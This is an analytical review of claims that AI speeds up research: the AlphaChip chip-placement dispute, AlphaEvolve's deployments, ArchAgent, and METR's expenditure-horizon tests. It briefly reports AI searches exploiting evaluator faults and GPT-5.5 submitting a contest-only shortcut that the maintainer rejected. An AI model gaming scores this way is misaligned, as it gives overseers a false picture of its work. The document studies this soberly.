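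The paper does not report how long engineers spent on each circuit or each stage of the work. Markov points out that the human time might include idle time or changes to the circuit's function, which faster placement would not remove.

The six-hour figure also excludes pre-training, which took 48 hours on 20 other circuits. That adds almost ten hours per circuit if divided among the five circuits in the paper's main results, or about two hours per layout if divided among the 25 layouts that Google later used in a single chip. Either amount is small compared with weeks of human work, but large compared with software that finishes in minutes.

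### Tests on open circuits

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method on openly available circuits. Google's researchers objected to this first paper. The San Diego group then repeated and extended the work in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. The results below come from the later paper.

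The team prepared three designs, with 133, 220 and 324 macros, for three manufacturing processes each, making nine test cases. They ran AlphaChip, simulated annealing, an academic program called RePlAce and a commercial placement tool from Cadence, and they collected layouts from human experts. Simulated annealing, which Nvidia's NVCell also uses, makes random changes and accepts some that worsen the layout early on so that it doesn't get stuck. For every layout, the same Cadence software then placed the small cells, routed the wires and measured the results.

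The table shows the results for the 220-macro design, a processor called BlackParrot, in a 45-nanometre process. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Time to place macros | Proxy cost | Final wire length | Total timing violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 64 hours | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns |
| Simulated annealing | 11.2 hours | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns |
| RePlAce | 19 minutes | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 868 ns |
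| Cadence's tool | 20 minutes | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 356 ns |
| Human expert | Under 12 hours | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 322 ns |

AlphaChip was the slowest method, produced the longest wires and used far more hardware. At the cloud prices the team quotes, its run cost about $2,100, compared with $36 for annealing. The team estimates that AlphaChip would run 2.6 times as fast on the set-up Google suggests. That would cut the run to 25 hours, still about 75 times as long as Cadence's tool needed.

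The human time matters most for the original claim. The experts finished each design in under 12 hours, so a six-hour program would have been at most twice as fast. Placing the macros of a finished circuit once is easier than placing them in a live project, where the circuit keeps changing and engineers have to start again. The months Google reported may well be accurate, but if so, engineers probably spent much of that time repeating the work and waiting.

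Cadence's tool used less wire than AlphaChip in all nine cases, and annealing used less than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven. On the two larger designs, the human experts did better than AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of six cases. However, AlphaChip had smaller timing violations than Cadence's tool in three of the nine cases.

Timing results are also noisy. When the team trained AlphaChip nine times on the same small circuit, total timing violations ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Google's paper reported better timing on only five circuits, and Markov objects that it didn't test whether the differences could be due to chance.

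The table also suggests why a good score may not lead to a good chip. The human expert's layout had the worst proxy cost but the fewest timing violations. The team also compared 30 AlphaChip layouts of one circuit using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Proxy cost had a correlation of 0.40 with final wire length, but only 0.09 with total timing violations.

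Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), three of the original authors, responded to a similar finding from the first study in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They argue that machine learning often succeeds by training on a target loosely related to the real goal, as when language models learn by guessing the next word. They also criticise the first study for including only layouts with a low proxy cost, which the revised study does too. This criticism is fair because correlations usually look weaker over a narrow range. But engineers choose among good layouts, and in that range proxy cost is a poor predictor of timing.

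### Markov's meta-analysis

Markov compared the evidence from the *Nature* paper, the San Diego team and a second Google team whose critical paper the company declined to publish. He concluded that AlphaChip did worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software, and that it was slower than the commercial software. On one older public circuit, the second Google team measured a wire length of 44.1 for Google's method, 60 per cent more than the 27.5 for RePlAce.

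Patrick Madden of Binghamton University averaged results over 18 chips and found a smaller gap. He says in *Updates Spark Uproar*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Google's method used 35 per cent more wire than RePlAce, and simulated annealing used 17 per cent more. The magazine asked Google for its own benchmark results but did not receive them.

These sources overlap, so they are not independent confirmations. Madden took his figures for Google's method from the San Diego team. Goldie and her co-authors say that Markov helped write the second Google team's paper and did not disclose this in his article. In an earlier version of that article, *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023), he states that he works for Synopsys, which sells competing design software, and that Kahng supervised his doctorate. Kahng also helped create RePlAce.

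Markov's article also repeats allegations of research misconduct from a former Google employee's lawsuit, which Goldie and her co-authors deny. *Nature* attached a warning to the AlphaChip paper in September 2023 while it investigated. A year later, it removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors.

### Google's objections and the critics' answers

Goldie and her co-authors argue that the first San Diego study left out pre-training and so did not test their method. They compare this to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, on a version that had never seen a game of Go. In their test on Ariane, an open processor design, a system without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six hours.

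The critics replied that Google had not released a pre-trained model at the time, and that its instructions described results without pre-training as comparable or better. Google released a model in August 2024, and Cheng and colleagues used it in the revised study, including for the table above. On Ariane, it took at least as long as an untrained system to reach a good layout. Pre-training helped on a larger circuit with 532 macros, which the team made from four copies of Google's version of Ariane. Training from scratch failed on that circuit, while Google's model produced a layout after 189 hours. Annealing took ten hours, and its layout needed 12 per cent less wire than the one from Google's model, according to an estimate made before routing. Cadence's tool took five minutes and needed 22 per cent less wire by the same estimate.

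Google's researchers also objected that the first study had stopped training too early and used too little computing power, with 26 programs gathering practice layouts instead of 512, and eight graphics processors instead of 16. The revised study used 256 gathering programs, doubled the recommended length of training and repeated runs that failed. It kept eight processors, citing a later Google paper that recommends this set-up. The team also checked its installation on Google's own version of Ariane and got a proxy cost of 0.761, slightly better than the 0.787 Google had published. A faulty installation is therefore unlikely to explain AlphaChip's poor results, although the revised study still used less computing power than Google's original work.

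The dispute over the circuits is harder to settle. The first study used 45- and 12-nanometre processes, whereas Google designs chips at 7 nanometres and below. Goldie and her co-authors say that congestion appears at lower densities in the newer processes, so the reward may need different weights for older ones. Markov answers that the wire-length estimate works at any scale because shrinking a layout shrinks every wire by the same factor, but this does not address congestion.

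Cheng and colleagues also ran tests on a 7-nanometre process designed for research. On that process, BlackParrot needed 31 per cent less wire with Cadence's tool than with AlphaChip, about the same gap as at 45 nanometres. They also converted Google's 7-nanometre version of Ariane for use with other tools. But the released files lack the information needed to finish the layout, so nobody outside Google can measure the design's final power or timing.

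The new evidence favours Google on one point, the role of the starting layout. Google's software used a rough layout from a commercial tool when grouping the small cells, and the first San Diego study found that this shortened the wires by up to 10 per cent. Critics suspected that AlphaChip owed part of its success to this undisclosed step. In the revised study, the researchers tried several starting layouts, and none at all, and got very similar final results.

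### The commercial tools in Google's own test

Goldie and her co-authors consider it unfair to compare their method with secret commercial software that was released years later and could have copied it. Cheng and colleagues therefore also tested the 2019 version of Cadence's tool, which predates Google's announcement of its method, on the Ariane circuit in the 7-nanometre research process. It needed 13 per cent less wire than AlphaChip, although its timing violations were somewhat larger.

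Google's best evidence on this question is a test it ran in May 2020. For each of 20 circuits from its TPU chips, the responsible engineer ranked layouts using only their final measurements, without knowing which method had made them. Seven other experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 circuits to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. It also came first more often than the human designers.

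The test was carefully designed. It used real circuits and final results, and the judges did not know which method had produced each result. But Google has not published the measurements or named the tools, citing licence terms that forbid public comparisons. The test also compared the quality of the results rather than the time each method took.

Both sets of results could be right. AlphaChip had been trained on circuits from the same family of chips, which may have helped it more on Google's designs than on unfamiliar ones. Markov suspects that Google's circuits are less tightly packed than most commercial ones, which would make placement easier. The people running the commercial tools may also have differed in skill. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to run all the methods on Google's circuits, which only Google has.

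### What production use proves

Google has manufactured chips with AlphaChip's layouts. Goldie and her co-authors list 10 layouts in the TPU v5e, which taped out in August 2020, 15 in the v5p in September 2021 and 25 in Trillium in October 2022. Google used seven more in its Axion processor in 2024. The company also says MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip maker, has extended the method for its own chips.

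Markov suggests that Google may have used its own tool out of loyalty, on parts of the chip where a mediocre layout does no harm. He adds that many random attempts, or annealing, could also have produced some good layouts. Goldie and her co-authors call the loyalty explanation absurd, because Google would not risk a multi-billion-dollar project to support a research paper. They say it took a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the measurements. The growing number of layouts is good evidence that the TPU engineers found them at least acceptable, but it cannot show that annealing or a commercial tool would have done worse, because Google has not described what happened when engineers tried those on the same parts.

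AlphaChip's use in production is even weaker evidence that it speeds up chip design. Google DeepMind says AlphaChip has been "accelerating the design cycle", but gives no project length with or without it. The gap between TPU tape-outs was 13 months both times across the three chips, while the number of AlphaChip layouts rose from ten to 25. AlphaChip may still have saved time, since later chips may have been harder to design and Google may time its releases for business reasons.

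If macro placement takes three months of a 24-month programme and no other work can proceed during that time, then by Amdahl's law doing it instantly would speed up the cycle by a factor of only 24/21, or about 1.14.

### What outsiders still cannot check

Tests on open circuits show that AlphaChip, as released, is not generally better than the best earlier methods and needs far more computing power. These findings answer a narrower question than the one Google raised. Other researchers have also reproduced the San Diego team's annealing results. AlphaChip's results are harder to reproduce because two runs with identical settings on the same machine can differ so much that one succeeds and the other fails.

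Cheng and colleagues write that neither the data nor the code behind the *Nature* paper was fully available as of November 2025, and that they knew of no published reproduction by outsiders. Goldie and her co-authors call AlphaChip "fully open-source" and say that a separate team at Google reproduced the results. The two sides partly mean different things by "open." Google has released the learning code and a trained model, but it provides two supporting programs only as executables, without source code, and has not released the TPU circuits used for training and testing.

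The critics' results have also been hard to check because of secrecy. Goldie and her co-authors say they asked more than ten times for the processed circuit files behind the first study's 45-nanometre results and never received them. Cheng and colleagues have since put all their data and scripts online, but they publish their 12-nanometre results only as ratios to protect the manufacturer's secrets.

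Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* credits them with cutting this stage of design "from months to hours", a claim that people outside Google still cannot test.

Google could allow a test without publishing its circuits. Outside engineers could sign a confidentiality agreement and run annealing and current commercial tools on the same TPU circuits, with time limits and settings that both sides accept beforehand. They could publish only the relative results, as the San Diego team did for its 12-nanometre circuits. That would show which method makes the best layouts. To measure the time saved, they would also need Google's records of when engineers started and finished each layout, how often they had to redo it, and whether anyone was waiting for it.

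## Algorithm search in production use: AlphaEvolve and similar systems

Unlike AlphaChip, which only places the parts of a chip, AlphaEvolve can improve almost any program, provided that another program can score the result. Google DeepMind announced it in May 2025. Google has put several of AlphaEvolve's discoveries into production and has checked at least one of them in its live data centres as well as in simulation.

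### How the search works

Google DeepMind had already built two narrower systems. AlphaTensor looked only for faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks work with. FunSearch had a language model rewrite one short function, and it typically needed millions of attempts.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that the newer system can change hundreds of lines of code and needs only thousands of attempts. To start it, an engineer writes the evaluator, supplies a seed program that must run but can be crude, and marks the parts the system may change.

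The software picks a parent program from its store, which at first holds only the seed, and puts it into a prompt with its scores and a few other stored programs. A language model proposes an edit, listing the lines to remove and their replacements. The software applies the edit, runs the evaluator on the new program, and stores that program with its scores. It then picks another parent.

AlphaEvolve keeps a varied population of programs, some of which develop in separate groups, because a search that always picked the highest scorer would soon get stuck on small variations of one idea. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produces many proposals, and a stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, occasionally adds a better one. The evaluator can run quick tests first, so that bad candidates fail before using much computing power.

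AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. AlphaEvolve made 15 successive edits to a standard optimisation program, and the improved program found the new method. This answered a question that had been open for 56 years, but Google does not report using the method.

### What Google put into service

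Google's scheduling software, Borg, assigns jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while its processors are still half idle, the spare processor capacity is wasted. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula, only a few lines long, that ranks the available machines for each new job. The team tested it in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not seen, then deployed it across Google's machines. Later measurements matched the simulator's results and showed that the formula recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. Outsiders can't repeat that measurement, but a check on the live system is better evidence than there is for most of the chip makers' claims.

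The second result concerns a kernel, a small core routine that a training run calls repeatedly. This kernel multiplies large matrices by splitting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' shape and the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size. The team timed candidates on real TPUs and held out half of the matrix shapes for the final test. The kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's training time fell by 1 per cent.

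AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each word to the others. Novikov and colleagues report a speedup of 32 per cent, and Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports up to 32.5 per cent. The kernel belongs to a model that serves users on GPUs, so the speedup reduces the GPU time needed to run that model but not to train it.

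In the fourth result, AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU by removing some unnecessary bits from the RTL. Google's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Novikov and colleagues add that the synthesis software used later in the design process found the same saving independently. The finished chip may therefore be no smaller than it would have been without AlphaEvolve.

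### From a faster kernel to a shorter training run

The two kernel figures look far apart, but a short calculation connects them. Let f be the kernel's share of training time before the change. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23, or 81.3 per cent, of its former time, which is a saving of 18.7 per cent. Training as a whole became 1 per cent shorter, so:

f × 0.187 = 0.01, which gives f = 0.053

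The kernel took about 5 per cent of training time, or 4.3 per cent if Google means that the kernel now takes 23 per cent less time. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast kernel would have cut training time by only about 5 per cent. The actual speedup shortens a hypothetical 100-day run to 99 days.

### Computing power and calendar time

Most of these results save computing power. Whether they also bring a result forward depends on what the research was waiting for.

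| Result | What it saves directly | When it would shorten a research cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Better scheduling, 0.7% | Computing power | If experiments were waiting for machines |
| Faster training kernel, 1% | Computing power and training days | If the next step was waiting for the run to finish |
| Faster attention kernel, up to 32.5% | Computing power for running models | If researchers were waiting for the model's output |
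| Kernel tuning in days | Engineers' time | If training was waiting for the tuned kernel |
| Simpler TPU circuit | Possibly nothing, since other software found it too | If it spared engineers a round of redesign |

If computing power were the only limit on a research programme, 0.7 per cent more of it would shorten a year's work by two and a half days. The actual gain in time is probably smaller, because the recovered capacity is spread across all of Google's services and research has other limits too. At Google's scale, the recovered capacity is still worth a lot of money.

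The fourth row of the table contains Google's only direct claim of that period about the speed of the work itself. Novikov and colleagues write that tuning the kernel used to take several months of dedicated engineering and now takes days of automated experiments. The earlier time given in the announcement is weeks, not months. If the automated search takes three days, the task speed-up is 30 if tuning used to take three months and 7 if it used to take three weeks. Neither figure includes the time engineers spent preparing the search. Training could go ahead with the old rule in the meantime, so the faster tuning probably brought few training runs forward. Faster tuning would matter more for a new generation of chips, which have no well-tuned kernels yet.

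A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that Google regularly uses the system in designing its next TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into the silicon. The post does not give the area or power saved, or explain whether synthesis software would have found this one too. AlphaEvolve also made Google's Spanner database write 20 per cent less data to storage for each byte users asked to save, which again saves resources rather than time.

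AlphaEvolve has been available to everyone through Google Cloud since July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects results from customers. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 candidates. If throughput limits how soon Klarna can test a new model, that could halve the wait. Substrate, a semiconductor company, made its simulations of chip printing several times faster and used the gain to run much larger ones, so its simulations may take as long as before. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, reports that it can now routinely test optimisations that used to take too long to explore. This is extra work, so it counts as value uplift. Google chose these examples for a product announcement, so customers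 with disappointing results are unlikely to appear.

### Two days instead of months

Google DeepMind's 2026 post also makes the boldest claim about time. It says AlphaEvolve found better cache replacement policies in two days, a job that "previously required a concerted, human-intensive effort spanning months". A cache is a small, fast memory for data the processor is likely to need soon, and the replacement policy determines which data to remove when the cache is full.

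The claim almost certainly refers to *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Berkeley and Google connected AlphaEvolve to a simulator that counts how many instructions a processor completes per clock cycle. They used two sets of recorded programs, one from Google's workloads and the other from SPEC 2006, a standard collection on which designers have competed for years. The table shows the gain over a simple default policy, which discards the data the processor has left unused for longest. In both cases the simulated processor also fetched some data in advance.

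| Workload | Best earlier policy | ArchAgent's policy | Lead | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google workloads, four cores | 2.9% | 8.2% | 5.3% | 2 days |
| SPEC 2006, one core | 7.0% | 8.0% | 0.9% | 18 days |

For the Google workloads, Gupta and colleagues write that designing a policy by hand "would require" months, but Google DeepMind writes in its post that it "previously required" months. Gupta and colleagues were estimating work that nobody had done, since they describe such workloads as unexplored. The workloads left plenty of room for improvement, because the best policy for SPEC 2006 ran 9.5 per cent slower on them than the simple default.

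For SPEC 2006, Gupta and colleagues asked the creators of earlier policies how long development had taken, excluding time spent writing papers, and concluded that ArchAgent was three to five times faster. That implies 54 to 90 days of human work for a gain that took ArchAgent 18 days. The comparison is useful because it covers the same problem, but it relies on a few people's recollections of projects that ended years ago. It also excludes the researchers' own work on ArchAgent, which included writing the prompts, annotating the starting code, and checking by hand that the winning policy could be built in hardware. Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, told Tom's Hardware that the project still needed a lot of human guidance.

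These policies exist only as code in a simulator, so engineers would still have to write one in RTL and verify it. Saving two months on the policy brings tape-out forward only if that work was on the critical path.

### Diminishing returns

ArchAgent gained about 2.7 per cent per day on the Google workloads, roughly 50 times its 0.05 per cent per day on SPEC 2006. The ratio is only a rough guide, since the two searches simulated different processors and ran tests of different lengths. Slower progress on SPEC 2006 is to be expected, because earlier policies had already reached 90 per cent of the best possible hit rate, the share of requests for which the data is in the cache. Human designers had also faced this shrinking room for improvement, and winning margins in the field were falling before AI arrived.

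The search can take months. *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, applied the method to prefetching, which means guessing what data the processor will need and fetching it early. After two months, its design beat the winner of a 2026 competition by 0.3 per cent overall. It did better by 2 percentage points on single processors with little memory bandwidth, but worse by about 1.5 per cent on chips with several cores. The paper does not report how long the human winners took, so it does not show whether the search was faster.

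Gonzalez and colleagues also examined more than 12,000 candidates from the first and longest stage of the search. About half contributed nothing because they failed to run or performed poorly. The best score kept rising, but the average candidate was no better at the end than at the beginning. The winning design mostly combined known ideas, and the researchers describe its novelty as limited.

Gains can become large again when researchers move to a new problem. When Gupta and colleagues let ArchAgent tune the finished SPEC policy separately for each program, it gained another 1.5 per cent in less than eight days. A speed-up measured on a new problem is therefore a poor predictor of the speed-up in a field that has to keep improving the same design. This also applies to OpenAI's first pass over AMD's circuits. Progress speed-up depends partly on how often researchers can find new problems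 worth solving.

### Why the evaluator decides what the search finds

The language model in such a system produces many bad ideas, and only the evaluator filters them out. This limits the method to problems that a program can score. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that require manual experiments.

The evaluator's speed also limits how fast the search can progress. Each generation of programs builds on the scores of the last, so if one test takes an hour, an 18-day search can run at most 432 successive generations. With a 12-hour test, the limit is 36. Extra computers let the system test more candidates at once, but they allow more generations only if they also make each test faster. Simulating a billion instructions for one SPEC program can take over 12 hours, and some multicore tests take two to four days. Gupta and colleagues therefore used shorter tests during the search and full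 ones at the end. Some policies that did well in the short tests did not do well in the full ones.

A search optimises whatever the evaluator measures, so it can exploit the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator doesn't check that a program still does the whole job, a candidate can look faster because it does less. For example, one of ArchAgent's early policies appeared to beat the previous best by 3 to 4 per cent, but the gain came from a fault that made the simulator fail to track some memory operations. The simulator had a check for this, but the version the team built for speed left it out.

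Random error can also produce a false speed-up. Suppose a search tests 1,000 candidates, none of them better than the original, and each timing is off by about 1 per cent in either direction. The best of the 1,000 will then look about 3 per cent faster by luck. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found a similar effect in a search for better ways of combining a language model's answers to mathematics questions. The winners' accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent on new questions, while the accuracy of a plain majority vote among several answers fell by about 5 per cent. The new questions were probably harder, which would explain the drop in the majority vote but not the winners' additional drop.

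A second test on fresh data removes most of this kind of error, and Google ran one for both the scheduling formula and the tiling rule. Those two problems are also unusually safe, because a bad candidate could waste resources but could not give a wrong answer. The formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, and the tiling rule changes how the kernel divides a calculation without changing what it calculates. Changes to the attention kernel and the TPU circuit could introduce wrong answers, so human experts had to check them, and any estimate of the time saved should include their hours.

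### Simpler searches at equal cost

AlphaEvolve has many parts, and it is unclear how much they add to the language model inside it. Gideoni and colleagues compared two simple methods with more elaborate systems on the same budget. In random sampling, the model writes many separate programs and the best one is kept. In sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, is shown a random selection of those that ran, and writes another batch. Because AlphaEvolve's code is not public, the main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same type. For the machine-learning competitions, the comparison was with AIDE, which was designed for such competitions.

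| Test | Budget | Random sampling did at least as well on | Sequential sampling did at least as well on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems, against ShinkaEvolve | $20 per problem | 4 | 6 |
| 10 optimisation tasks, against ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs per task | 8 | 8 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions, against AIDE | 24 hours each | 2 | 6 |

The simple methods were also quicker on the mathematical problems, taking one to three hours compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can test many programs at once. However, luck may have affected the results, since ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem. AlphaEvolve, probably with a much larger budget, also did far better than the $20 searches on one of the nine problems, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. It reached 593, while none of the $20 searches got past 438.

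Other tests favour a more structured search. When Novikov and colleagues switched off the evolutionary part of AlphaEvolve and gave the model the same starting program every time, results got worse on both problems they tried. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports better results from selecting better programs more often as parents than from selecting parents at random.

*JAXBench* (2026), a test in which AI systems write kernels for TPUs, helps to reconcile these findings. It gives results for five kernels, with 144 attempts at each. Separate attempts produced an average speedup of only 1.07 times, mainly because they yielded a correct program for just one of the five kernels. Letting the model revise its earlier attempts raised the average to 2.43, and adding more context to the prompt raised it to 3.82. Autocomp, a specialised search system, reached 3.79. On hard programming tasks, then, feedback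 from earlier attempts makes a large difference, but the particular search method may add little beyond that.

Results from open versions of AlphaEvolve support the same conclusion. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve did so on three of the nine problems they tested. These comparisons use AlphaEvolve's published scores, and the cost of producing those scores is unknown. *TurboEvolve* noted in April 2026 that no public version of AlphaEvolve allowed a rerun at equal cost. Google's cloud service may now make such a rerun possible. None of these studies test Google's production results, which depend on the company's own workloads and evaluators.

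### The time people spend on the problem

Gideoni and colleagues found that how people set up a problem matters more than the search. On one of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve and the three cheaper searches all lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the programs could explore a wider class of functions. With the same $20, every method they reran reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first. Expert advice in the prompt also matters. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result on a circle-packing problem in all three runs with its usual prompt, which includes such advice, but in only one of three runs without the advice.

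Accounts of how long this preparation takes vary widely. Google DeepMind said in its announcement that most of its mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months working out which constraints and goals would lead the system to valid solutions. They often discovered what they needed to specify only after seeing the first results.

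Suppose a task takes 12 weeks by hand. With AlphaEvolve, an expert spends four weeks on the set-up, and the search then takes two days. The task speed-up is 42 if we count only the search, but 2.8 (84 days divided by 30) if we also count the set-up. If the expert can reuse the evaluator for a second task of the same size, the two tasks together take 32 days instead of 168, and the speed-up rises to 5.3.

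## Tests that set AI agents against measured human effort

Most of the speed-ups described so far are based on someone's memory or guess of how long people would have taken. Some researchers have instead given AI agents a task with a clear score and compared the outcome with the hours or money that people spent on the same kind of work. The accuracy of this comparison depends on how well the human effort was recorded.

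### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed comparing how much AI agents and people improve a score on the same budget. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two improvements are equal. The agent achieves more than a person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

Let A(x) be the agent's improvement after spending x dollars, and H(x) the person's. The horizon is the value of x at which the two curves cross:

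A(x) = H(x)

If each 1 per cent gain costs a person c dollars, then H(x) = x/c, and the horizon is c times the agent's percentage gain at that point. The agent's spending includes the use of the model and the computing power for its experiments.

The measure assumes that agents progress quickly at first and run out of ideas sooner than people. METR compares the agents to apple pickers who can reach only the low branches. Running such an agent twice does not double the progress, because the first run has already found the improvements the agent can reach.

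### How much work the human records took

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants train the model on eight H100 graphics processors until it reaches a fixed loss, a score for how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Each record builds on the previous one's code. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up.

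To estimate the human effort, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records. They recalled spending 142 hours on six of them, which together gained 9.8 per cent. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, then multiplied its estimates by 1.58 because they were too low for those six. Both methods give an estimate of roughly 16 hours per 1 per cent gain, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The effort needed for a given gain varied widely. One of the six records took 5 hours and gained 1.3 per cent, while another took 16 hours and gained 0.3 per cent.

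If every 1 per cent had cost 16 hours, the whole contest would have taken far more work than METR thinks it did. The number of 1 per cent steps, N, in a 33-fold gain is:

1.01^N = 33, which gives N = ln 33 / ln 1.01 ≈ 350

At 16 hours each, 350 steps would take 5,600 hours. METR estimates that all 82 records took only about 1,650 hours, or $250,000. The figures differ because the early gains were much cheaper. METR estimates that each 1 per cent gain before about record 19 cost around $200, or 80 minutes of work. Using separate rates before and after that point gives a total close to METR's.

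| Part of the contest | Speed-up | Steps of 1% | Hours per step | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about record 19 | 14.2 | 267 | 1.3 | About 360 |
| From there to record 82 | 2.3 | 85 | 16 | About 1,360 |

Early contestants mostly copied or adapted published methods, and nobody counted the hours people had spent inventing those methods. In an earlier note, METR (2026) found that only one of the first 20 records was based on an idea that originated in the contest, compared with a third of the later ones.

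The constant is also doubtful for the later records, because returns usually diminish. METR describes this with a standard formula from the economics of research, in which A is the speed of the code and R depends on research effort:

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

If β is 1, doubling the speed of the code doubles the effort needed to make it another 1 per cent faster, while if β is 0, that effort stays the same. The later records roughly doubled the speed with steady effort per step, which implies a β near 0, but METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Its evidence that the effort stayed steady comes largely from the language model's guesses, which agreed only weakly with what the contributors remembered.

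The true human effort is probably above 16 hours. One contributor reported spending about 500 more hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas, which would raise the total by 30 per cent. The estimate also excludes time spent by people who tried but never set a record.

### Six models start from record 78

METR gave six models the code from record 78, set in March 2026, along with 32 H100s and up to $10,000 each over five days. It chose a late record because, in earlier runs from record 12, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 applied improvements it already knew from later records. Starting late also has a drawback, because AI agents had contributed to some of the records before number 78 and may have already found some of the gains that are easy for agents to find.

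To rule out lucky timings, METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving both with a horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, making the code about 1.5 per cent faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1 per cent faster. METR equates gains of this size to one or two human contributions.

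The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted those responsible for about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's faster data loading, but rejected a change that stopped training part of the model once the loss was within 0.001 of the target. That change helps in the contest but would probably be useless elsewhere.

The horizons themselves depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work, as METR's own check shows.

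| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and GPT-5.5 is ahead in the top row. The gains in speed are much more reliable than the dollar figures. METR estimates that a person would need 24 hours of work, or three working days, to match Opus 4.8's 1.5 per cent gain. The agents' runs lasted up to five days, so these results give no evidence that an agent working alone finishes sooner.

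METR considers its set-up wasteful because experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. It expects a better set-up to save money but not to raise the largest speed-up much. The test also leaves out people working with agents, a combination METR expects to do better than people or agents alone if the people use the agents well.

### Newer models and a longer run

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR did not test several newer models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* includes both among the 18 models it tested in 153 runs. Prime Intellect, which sells computing power, used a related version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents had no internet access and started from code that needed 3,290 steps, while the best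 human claim was 2,600 steps.

Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82 per cent of the gap. Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent and GPT-5.5 only 8 per cent. Most models found similar ideas, and no run produced a fundamentally new method. The strongest models stood out by repeating borderline tests and returning to failed ideas after other parts of the code had changed.

These results show rapid improvement between models, but they can't be used to calculate a speed-up over people because Prime Intellect did not measure the hours behind the human record. The models may also have learned some of the winning methods in training. Agents can outperform people on this task, at least for a while. Prime Intellect reported in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) that Opus 4.7 had reached 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the human baseline of 2,990 at the time. That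 experiment used about 14,000 hours of processor time across two agents.

### A 52-fold gain on easier code

Anthropic reports far larger gains on the training-code exercise mentioned earlier, in which a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026.

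Both 52 and 4 describe the code, so dividing one by the other does not tell us how much faster the research goes. To calculate the speed-up on the task, we would need to know how long a person takes to reach 52 and how long the model took, and Anthropic gives neither. If each further fourfold gain took a person another four to eight hours, reaching 52 would take 11 to 23 hours, since 52 is about 4 to the power of 2.85. Later gains are usually harder, so a person might need much longer or never get there.

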